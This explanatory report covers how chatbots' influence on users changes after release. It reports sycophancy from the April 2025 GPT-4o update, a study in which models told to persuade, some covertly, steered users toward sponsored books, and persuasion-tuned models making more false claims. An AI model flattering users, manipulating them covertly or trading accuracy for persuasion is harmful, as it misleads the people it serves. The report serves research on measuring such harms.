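# Changes in the influence of AI systems on their users after release, and how to test for them

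## What can change after release, and what counts as new influence?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can change people's minds about a tax, influence their decisions about a job, leave them calmer or more agitated, or get them into the habit of asking a chatbot before every decision. Developers and outside researchers examine some of these effects around the time a system is released. Over the months or years that the system stays in use, its developer alters it, may train it on users' reactions, and may let it store what each user has told it. Its effects on people can then differ from those measured at release. To tell whether this has happened, researchers need a list of what changes in a deployed system and a definition of influence strict enough to distinguish a change in the system from a change in its users.

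### The parts that change

Suppose that in January 2026 a user asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about a quarrel with her sister, and in June she asks a similar question. The name on the screen is the same, but a different language model writes the answer. In January the quick everyday model was GPT-5.2 Instant. In May OpenAI began moving all users to GPT-5.5 Instant, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it continues a text, and a new model has new weights.

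Developers also update models without renaming them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a February change to GPT-5.2 Instant that made its tone more measured, and a March change to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". Both entries describe the new behavior but not how OpenAI produced it, so a user cannot tell whether the company changed the model's weights or something else in the system.

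The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words, can change without new weights. On 22 January OpenAI changed the one for GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. Run-time settings can also change without new weights. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and on 10 January OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the setting meant for longer thought by mistake, and restored it on 4 February.

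By June the user's account may hold a memory of earlier chats, perhaps with notes on the sister, which the system gives the model along with the new question. The May release added more personalization, at first for paying subscribers on the web. Axios judged that the new default's greater accuracy and more personal manner "could increase people's reliance on it".

A router sends each message to one of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a single product with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, with smaller models taking over once a user reaches a usage limit. Two questions sent a minute apart can therefore reach different models.

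Tools let a model search the web or read a mailbox, and the interface is what the user sees and touches. Developers keep adding to both. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, answers can now include calculators and other interactive elements, and some subscribers have a "dot", an agent that works between conversations and can text them first. An agent that can start a conversation can influence someone at times when a chatbot that only replies cannot.

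Users can also change after release. A user may come to trust the chatbot more, or less, and may bring it matters that she used to keep to herself. OpenAI described a shift of this kind among its users in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where it said that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. If the same words now influence a user more because she is lonelier or more trusting, the system has not acquired any new ability.

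Businesses that build products on another company's model are in much the same position. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on updates in the language model supply chain, points out that providers change weights, safety policies and serving systems while the API endpoint that customers call stays the same.

### How a chat model is trained and updated

Training begins with a base model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then fine-tune it, which means they train it further and so change its weights. According to OpenAI, its first round of fine-tuning trains the model to copy good responses written by people or by existing models.

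Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, the training process scores them, and the model's weights shift slightly to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model that rates responses. OpenAI combines several such signals, for instance whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and how much each one counts shapes the model's behaviour. A developer can therefore change a chatbot's character without writing new rules, by adding one signal or making another count for less. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what pleases them at the expense of what is accurate or good for them. OpenAI's early explanation was roughly that the signals had changed in this way.

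An update repeats the later stages of this process. OpenAI tries out many small adjustments separately, combines them into one candidate and evaluates it. If the results look good, it runs an A/B test. A small number of randomly chosen users get the candidate while the rest keep the old version, and the company compares thumbs up and down, stated preferences and patterns of use. Random assignment makes this a good design for measuring influence, but these measures show whether people liked the candidate and kept using it, not whether it changed what they believed or decided.

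Updates of this kind come in steps. The developer prepares a version, checks it and releases it to everybody, so there is a point at which someone could have tested the finished version. A step can include training on user feedback, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and emoji reactions that people gave the previous version.

In online learning, training repeats during deployment with no such built-in pause. It uses fresh data from the system's own users, so today's behaviour helps to produce tomorrow's training data. The router described in the GPT-5 system card is a small example. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include when users switch models by hand. The mix of answers people receive can therefore change even if the language models behind the router stay the same.

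Personalization usually leaves the weights unchanged. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes it as adaptation at inference time (while the model is producing an answer) to a person whose information was not in its training data. In one simple set-up, the researchers generated a summary of each participant's conversations so far at the end of each day and added it to the system prompt the next day. Each participant therefore gets a different system built on the same model, and a tester with a fresh account gets one that no long-standing user has.

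### Influence and influence drift

The words "influence" and "effect" invite loose use, and a comparison with something else is what makes them exact. The influence of a system is the difference it makes to what its users believe, choose, feel or rely on, compared with a stated alternative. Write M for the mean outcome in a group of people, V for a version of the system, A for the alternative and t for the time of the trial. Then

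$$I_t(V) = M_t(V) - M_t(A)$$

where chance decides who gets V and who gets A. The random assignment matters because people who choose to spend hours with a chatbot differ in many ways from people who don't, and a plain comparison of the two would credit the chatbot with all of those differences.

The measured influence of an AI system depends on the alternative it is compared with, which might be no help at all, a printed leaflet, a human adviser or a rival model. A chatbot may change opinions a good deal compared with no help, but hardly at all compared with a leaflet that makes the same case. The effect can also be zero or negative, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the popular word "uplift", which presupposes an improvement. It also advises researchers to treat the findings of a single trial as facts about one configuration,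 not about AI in general. Averages can hide influence too. If a system moves half its users to the left and half equally far to the right, average opinion stays the same, so the researcher has to choose an outcome that detects these shifts, such as movement towards the side the system argued for.

Influence drift is a change in this difference after release that is due to the system. Measuring it takes two versions: the current one, C, and a frozen release version, F, which is a kept and unchanged copy of the system as it stood when it was first evaluated and made available, with its instructions and memory settings. Both have to face comparable people in the same weeks:

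$$D_t = I_t(C) - I_t(F) = M_t(C) - M_t(F)$$

The alternative is the same for both versions, so it cancels out. Two groups are therefore enough to establish drift, but learning whether either version has an appreciable influence takes a third.

It may seem simpler to run a trial in January, run it again in June and subtract. The trouble becomes visible when the difference between the two results is split up:

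$$I_{June}(C) - I_{Jan}(F) = [I_{June}(C) - I_{June}(F)] + [I_{June}(F) - I_{Jan}(F)]$$

Only the first bracket is influence drift. The second compares the same system at two dates, so any difference comes from the people and their circumstances. In an invented example, the release version moves opinion on a policy by 4 points out of 100 more than a leaflet does in January, and the current version moves it by 7 points more than the leaflet in June. If the frozen copy scores 6 when tested again in June, users have become easier to move, which explains 2 points of the 3-point rise, and the system accounts for the other point. If the frozen copy scores 2, users have grown warier, and the system has gained 5 points of influence rather than 3.

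Medical statisticians face this problem in trials that add new treatments partway through, where they may want to reuse control patients who joined earlier. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, list what can bias such comparisons: a change in standard care, a different patient population, the season, or a pandemic. They also show that a statistical model can remove the bias, provided that time shifts outcomes equally in every group and that this shift simply adds to the effect of treatment. These are strong assumptions for chatbots, because a public that has learned to discount flattery will respond less to a flattering version and much as before to a dry one. A stand-alone January trial is an even weaker basis for comparison. Patients who joined the same trial earlier at least tend to share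 its admission rules and its way of measuring outcomes, as *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* notes, but a separate historical trial may share neither.

If the current version leads people to chat longer or confide more, the resulting influence counts as drift, because users are randomly assigned to versions and so the version caused the change. Memory also counts as part of the system. A frozen copy therefore has to start with the memory it had when it was first evaluated, which is normally empty. Otherwise, the comparison would miss any influence the system has gained by knowing the user.

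### Three meanings of "absent at release"

A claim that a chatbot has acquired a new influence implies that the influence was absent before, and people mean different things by that.

The behaviour may not have existed at release. For example, adding memory to a chatbot lets it bring up last month's quarrel to win an argument, which no instructions could have made it do before.

The ability may also have existed at release without the system expressing it. A model may be able to write a guilt-inducing plea when asked, yet never write one in ordinary use until someone edits the system prompt or changes a setting. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model's altered tendencies hardly showed in its answers when it reasoned first but appeared when its reasoning was switched off. A more thorough test at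 release can find a dormant ability, but not one that does not exist yet. The distinction between the two is not sharp, because, according to the evidence Kaplan cites, fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing internal features and does not create new ones.

The remaining possibility is that the effect existed at release but nobody measured it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it had not specifically evaluated for sycophancy before deployment. If a company or researcher first measures an effect a year after release, the finding may be important, but it is not evidence of drift. To test for drift, researchers can compare the current version with a frozen copy of the release version. If both have the same effect on people today, there has been no drift.

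### Behaviour in a test and effects on people

Much of what researchers call drift concerns the model alone. *Test Before You Deploy* uses "behavioral drift" for unintended changes in a model that can violate assumptions built into software that relies on it. Kaplan uses "disposition drift" for a change in a model's stable tendencies. Neither term covers effects on the user.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish a model's propensity from its efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative cues. Efficacy is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to it, compared with a baseline. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot a thousand questions about savings and finds false urgency in 80 of the replies. That count measures the chatbot's behaviour, and a computer can produce it overnight. Measuring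 the effect requires human participants, to see whether more savers move their money after talking to the chatbot than after reading a leaflet. A rise from 80 replies to 200 would be a good reason to suspect influence drift, but it would not itself be influence drift, since people might see through the false urgency every time.

The definition of influence above also doesn't specify the means. Persuasion is changing a person's attitude, belief or choice through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. A chatbot persuades a borrower fairly if it changes her mind by laying out two mortgage offers and working out when the more expensive one starts to pay off. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Manipulation bypasses people's reasoning by deceiving them or exploiting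 their weaknesses. The same chatbot manipulates the borrower if it falsely tells her that one of the offers ends tonight.

Many definitions also require that the manipulator intend to manipulate. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) quotes one that requires the influence to be both intentional and covert. Requiring intent suits a human swindler better than a trained model, which may have learned to trick users from a reward signal that nobody meant to reward trickery. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found no consensus definition and warned that, without one and without reliable ways to measure manipulation, nobody can rule out that systems learn to manipulate even though their designers never wanted it. A definition that leaves out intent covers such cases, but it makes manipulation harder to distinguish from plain error.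 A chatbot's false statements begin to look like manipulation only when they form a pattern that pushes users in the same direction, so a single wrong date would not count.

Real conversations mix the two, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach* acknowledges that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. It is therefore easier to measure the size of an influence first and examine its means separately. Both can change over time. A chatbot could influence its users as much in June as in January but use worse arguments and more flattery, and a trial that measured only the size of the influence would find no change.

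## How have product updates changed what chatbots do to their users?

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Developers rarely explain an update in such detail, so the case is useful for understanding how a routine change can alter the way a chatbot treats its users, and why checks before launch may not stop it.

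### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend its staff watched early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions, according to OpenAI's longer account, dated 2 May. Late on Sunday the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

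The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory, fresher data and other things, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably increased it further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

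Changes that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on users' ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 15% of the weight, the candid reply scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.56, so training still favours candour. If three separate adjustments each move 15% of the weight to the ratings, the ratings carry 45% and the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. Testing each adjustment alone would have shown the candid reply ahead all three times. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

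How much each change contributed is still unclear. OpenAI's shorter account attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer one adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account reports that OpenAI retrained the model with one change left out, which would be the direct way to measure the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

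### Why the checks let it through

Offline evaluations score a candidate model's answers to prepared prompts, without involving users. OpenAI's tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the April candidate generally did well on them. None tracked sycophancy, and the company's research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of the deployment process.

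OpenAI's safety evaluations that could block a launch tested mainly for direct harm by a malicious user, but also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Most did not test for the harm a sycophantic model can do to a well-meaning user in an ordinary conversation about a quarrel or a business idea. OpenAI also measured some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block a release.

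OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. People at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

The A/B test, by contrast, suggested that the small number of users who tried the candidate liked it. That is weak evidence against sycophancy, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also rewarded the model during training for the kind of reply that earns a thumbs-up, then used thumbs ratings as one of the measures in the test. If the ratings didn't reflect a harm during training, they were unlikely to reflect it in the test.

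OpenAI had good metrics for the update, but a few testers were uneasy about it. The company launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

If the company had asked users of both versions in the A/B test how sure they were of a decision before and after discussing it with ChatGPT, it could have estimated the influence drift that the update caused. The developer has acknowledged that the model's behaviour changed, but the case does not show how much the change affected people's beliefs and decisions.

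### What OpenAI promised and what followed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination (confident false statements), deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch. In the shorter account, it also said it was revising how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and the 2026 release notes do record small changes of tone.

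GPT-4o is no longer available. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and cut off most users' access. After protests, it restored GPT-4o as an option, then set the model's final shutdown for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* (2026).

Most of the figures for the later models come from OpenAI. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal article of 10 October 2026, reports the company's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It also reports OpenAI's finding that, in long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed the company's safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Outside researchers have also found improvements in later GPT versions. All of this evidence concerns the models'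 answers, so it makes a reduction in harmful influence on users likely but doesn't measure it.

The same article links long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, and counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. Digital Trends cautions that these links do not establish that the chatbot caused any of the events. The events also can't be attributed to the April update, which lasted only days, while GPT-4o was in ChatGPT from May 2024 and went through several major updates. A lawsuit may establish that GPT-4o harmed somebody, but determining whether an update made it more harmful requires comparing its versions.

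### Grok and the edited prompt

OpenAI's Sunday-night repair was quick because it only involved editing the system prompt. Bad edits are dangerous because they can take effect just as quickly. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt for the account that answers posts on X as Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", including in a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the edit was unauthorized and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

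Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said that whoever made the change had got around its review process for prompts. The company promised further checks. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had already blamed an unauthorized edit for an incident in February. This time xAI also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so that anyone could review and comment on each change, according to IT-Online.

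Publication helps outsiders as long as the published text is the text the system runs. But it doesn't reveal changes to the weights or to users' stored memories, and the effects of even a known edit can be unclear. The Decoder reported that Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust around the time of the 14 May edit, and that xAI did not clarify whether the edit was responsible.

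The incident shows what Grok wrote, but not whether it changed what readers believed. It was unusually easy to spot because Grok answered a question about baseball with a reply about South African politics. An instruction to favour certain products would be much harder to notice when the user has asked for a recommendation.

### Sponsored recommendations

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested an instruction of that kind in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants believed they would receive the book. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who chose without any steering would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

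Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five randomly assigned models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the model searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored. In the plainest version of the chat, the sponsored book came first but had a neutral description. In the other versions, the model was instructed to persuade the user to pick the sponsored book. One of these versions included labels and a warning, and another told the model to hide the persuasion.

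| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

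The accuracy figure measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

The two versions without labels or concealment resemble a product before and after an update. If a company had released the neutral chatbot and later added the instruction to persuade, the weights would be the same, but the share of people choosing sponsored books would have risen from 26.8% to 61.2%. That is an influence drift of 34.4 percentage points, measured among people the researchers assigned at random over the same week. Moving from a search page to a neutral chatbot produced only a small increase, which was not statistically significant. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models, so the result did not depend on one company's model.

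Salvi and colleagues also found that in almost every conversation the models praised the sponsored book more warmly than its catalogue description justified, and they often linked it to the tastes the user had described. The models also added caveats to the other books, or described them so flatly that there was little reason to want them. These ways of making the alternatives less appealing correlated more strongly with successful persuasion than any form of praise did. Because the models chose their tactics in response to each conversation, the analysis cannot prove that the tactics caused the users' choices. The models rarely made outright false claims in favour of a sponsored book, so a check for false statements alone would have missed most of the steering.

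With a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" mark beside each promoted book, 55.5% of participants still chose one. That was 5.7 points lower than with plain persuasion, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers tested the versions with labels and with concealment in February 2026, about two weeks after the end of the January trial that included plain persuasion, so any difference between the two groups of participants would be mixed up with the effect of the label. Both groups came from the same recruitment site under the same rules, so they probably did not differ much, but even a small difference could hide or exaggerate an effect of 5.7 points.

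Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasion reduced its influence and made that influence harder to notice. The share of participants choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 points because the models held back some of their stronger tactics, and the two-week interval can't easily explain a drop that large. Far more people still chose a sponsored book than with the neutral chatbot. Only 14.6% of participants reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot wasn't told to hide its persuasion.

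It is less clear whether the steering harmed anyone. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. About a third kept it, with no significant difference between the versions, and Salvi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models produced real conviction. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in each of the persuasion versions and barely changed among those who had used the search page. So a few people valued their choice less once they knew what had influenced it. Choosing a free e-book in a single session is also very different from choosing a mortgage, and repeated use could make people more trusting or more suspicious.

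Advertising has reached real chatbots. Salvi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 announcement that it was testing ads in ChatGPT, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called ads a last resort. They also cite ads in the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. An ad that is separate from the answer resembles the placement versions of the experiment, which had little effect. The large effect came from a model instructed to argue for the sponsor. The experiment offers no evidence that any company gives its chatbot such instructions, but it shows how large the effect would be if one did, and that most users would not notice.

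### Updates that take something away

Other updates affect people by removing something they had come to depend on. Replika is an AI companion app, and roughly half of its users considered themselves to be in a romantic relationship with their companion. In early February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic role play for all users without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and how Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February go back to their old companions.

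Most of the evidence on the scale of the reaction comes from Reddit. *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, a later paper by De Freitas and his co-authors, compares the Replika change with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5. The researchers collected 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each event and used a language model to classify them. Two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

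Anger at losing a paid feature would also produce negative posts, so the researchers ran surveys to distinguish grief from disappointment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that Replika users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their companion as by losing a favourite app, car or brand, but expected to mourn it more. Of the losses compared, they expected to mourn only a pet's more than the companion's. People who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write about poor mental health after the updates. However, the surveys asked people to imagine a loss, and people do not always predict their feelings well.

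The Reddit percentages are shares of posts, not of users. If a forum with 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative, received another 400 complaints after an update, the negative share would rise from 13% to 38%, even if a few dozen people had written all the new posts. An increase from a very low level can also sound larger than it is. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), citing the earlier research, reports that the share of posts related to mental health in the Replika forum increased fivefold after the change, but from 0.13% to 0.65%. De Freitas himself told the Harvard Gazette that people who post on Reddit are self-selected and probably heavier users than most, and that the analysis is based on the language of posts and is not a clinical assessment.

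Forum rules and embarrassment also affect what people write. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion users' Reddit posts, found that sexual role play was the main topic of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with AI. It could not establish whether the subject mattered little to users or whether moderation and self-censorship had reduced the number of posts about it. The Replika episode may therefore be a poor guide to what most companion users would miss.

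In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 changes that had disrupted people's relationships with AI companions, including the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and analysed about 7 million posts and comments surrounding 19 of them. They used Reddit forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to predict how the language in companion forums would have developed without the changes. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes, and several kinds of distress increased more when the change removed or severely restricted what had sustained the relationship.

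This is stronger evidence than the Replika figures alone, since a general rise in gloom would have appeared in the other forums too. But Do and colleagues included a change only if it ended access to a companion altogether or there was already a documented negative reaction to it. They did this to exclude trivial updates, but it means their averages describe updates that upset people, not updates in general.

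Replacing GPT-4o also showed that an update can reduce one harmful influence while causing distress. GPT-5, its replacement, was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Huiqian Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% showed signs of attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work and other practical tasks. The posts came from 381 accounts in a protest movement, so these percentages cannot be applied to all ChatGPT users.

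Users had become attached to GPT-4o before the update to GPT-5, and the update made that attachment visible. Someone who first used ChatGPT in September 2025 had no earlier model to miss. If researchers compared the two models only among new users, they might find that people became less attached to GPT-5, but they would miss the grief of existing users who lost GPT-4o. To detect that grief, they would need to recruit people who had used GPT-4o for months and randomly assign some of them to keep it.

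## How can fine-tuning make a model more persuasive or manipulative?

A political campaign might fine-tune a chatbot to win over more voters. Most companies fine-tune models for other purposes, such as better code or a friendlier tone, and any change in a model's influence on users is a side effect. Researchers have tested the effects of persuasion training in experiments with tens of thousands of people, but most research on side effects scores a model's answers to test questions.

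### Training a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments covered 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, on issues such as housing, immigration and public sector pay. Each participant rated their agreement with three statements about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then had a text conversation with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and afterwards the participants rated the same statements again.

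The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. It averaged 9.4 points across all the set-ups.

The early conversations gave the researchers a large set of examples in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. They used these examples for two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, they changed the weights of two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, so that the models imitated 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations. They also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations, to predict how persuasive a reply would be at a given point in a conversation. At each turn the persuading model wrote several candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score:

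$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \{r_1, \dots, r_k\}} R(h, r)$$

Here h is the conversation so far, R is the reward model's prediction, and k is the number of candidates, which was 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The predictions were used only to choose among the persuading model's replies, not to update its weights as scores are in reinforcement learning.

Using a reward model to select replies increased persuasion more than supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate successful conversations. The reward model added 2.32 points to the Llama models' baseline persuasive effect of 7.3, while supervised fine-tuning added a statistically insignificant 0.26. One possible reason is that some conversations succeed because the participant was easy to persuade, and a model learns little from copying those.

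The reward model helped less with models that their developers had already trained extensively for chat, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. It added 0.63 points on average, from a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If the persuasive effects of 12 candidate replies followed a bell curve and the reward model judged them perfectly, the best would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so halving the standard deviation would halve the gain.

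The table compares these gains with those from other changes in the same experiments.

| Change | Added persuasive effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward model selecting replies, Llama models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computation to train the base model (estimated from the trend) | 1.59 |
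| Reward model selecting replies, developers' own chat models | 0.63 |
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama models | 0.26 (not significant) |

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is the most informative about influence drift. A single experiment randomly assigned participants to one version or the other, so a change in the public cannot explain the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues believe that the versions were the same size and differed only in their post-training, which is all the training after the base model. OpenAI does not disclose its methods in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made the model more persuasive on purpose or while pursuing other aims. Both versions were instructed to persuade, so the 3.5 points measure a change in how well GPT-4o could persuade people when told to. People who used it for recipes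 or homework may have noticed no difference.

The researchers tried several forms of personalization. In the first experiment they gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation. Later they trained models and reward models on conversations that also came with details such as age, education and political party. No method added more than one point. A model learns much less about someone from a short questionnaire than it would from months of conversation, so these results are weak evidence about chatbots with long memories.

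When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so a 9-point shift would have shrunk to 3 or 4 points. Talking to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. But the participants were paid volunteers, and it is unclear how many people would choose to debate politics with a chatbot for nine minutes.

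### More claims, and more false ones

The models that persuaded best tended to make the most factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across set-ups. This does not prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, because an instruction to use evidence can also change a model's tone and the order of its arguments.

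Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Of all the claims, 81% counted as accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version. When the newer version was told to argue with facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which had not made them significantly more persuasive, raised their accuracy by 4.9 points.

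The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lies persuade. Either way, a developer who rewards persuasion may end up with a model that misleads people more often, even if nobody rewards it for lying.

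Hackenburg and colleagues also used machine learning to find the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, training and personalization. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average set-up.

The effect of an instruction can depend on the model that receives it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. They reused the instruction to argue with facts and evidence, which made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models much less persuasive. In the first of their two experiments, GPT-4.1 increased the share of people on its side of an issue by 17.1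 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 12.7 with the instruction to use facts and evidence. The other models' gains from that instruction in the same experiment were small enough to be noise. A business's chatbot could therefore become more or less persuasive unintentionally when the provider replaces the underlying model, even if the system prompt stays the same.

### A small open model in somebody else's hands

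Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two Llama models, and models of this size can run on a laptop. When the reward model selected its replies, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The researchers had first fine-tuned their copy of Llama for ordinary conversation, so neither figure measures how persuasive the model was when Meta released it. But a test without the reward model would have missed the 3-point gain. Meta could not have withdrawn the more persuasive system as OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, because Meta does not control copies on other people's computers.

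Inspecting the persuading model might not reveal the change either, because the reward model only selects replies and adding it leaves the persuading model's weights unchanged. A tester would have to examine the whole system, including any second model that chooses which replies users see.

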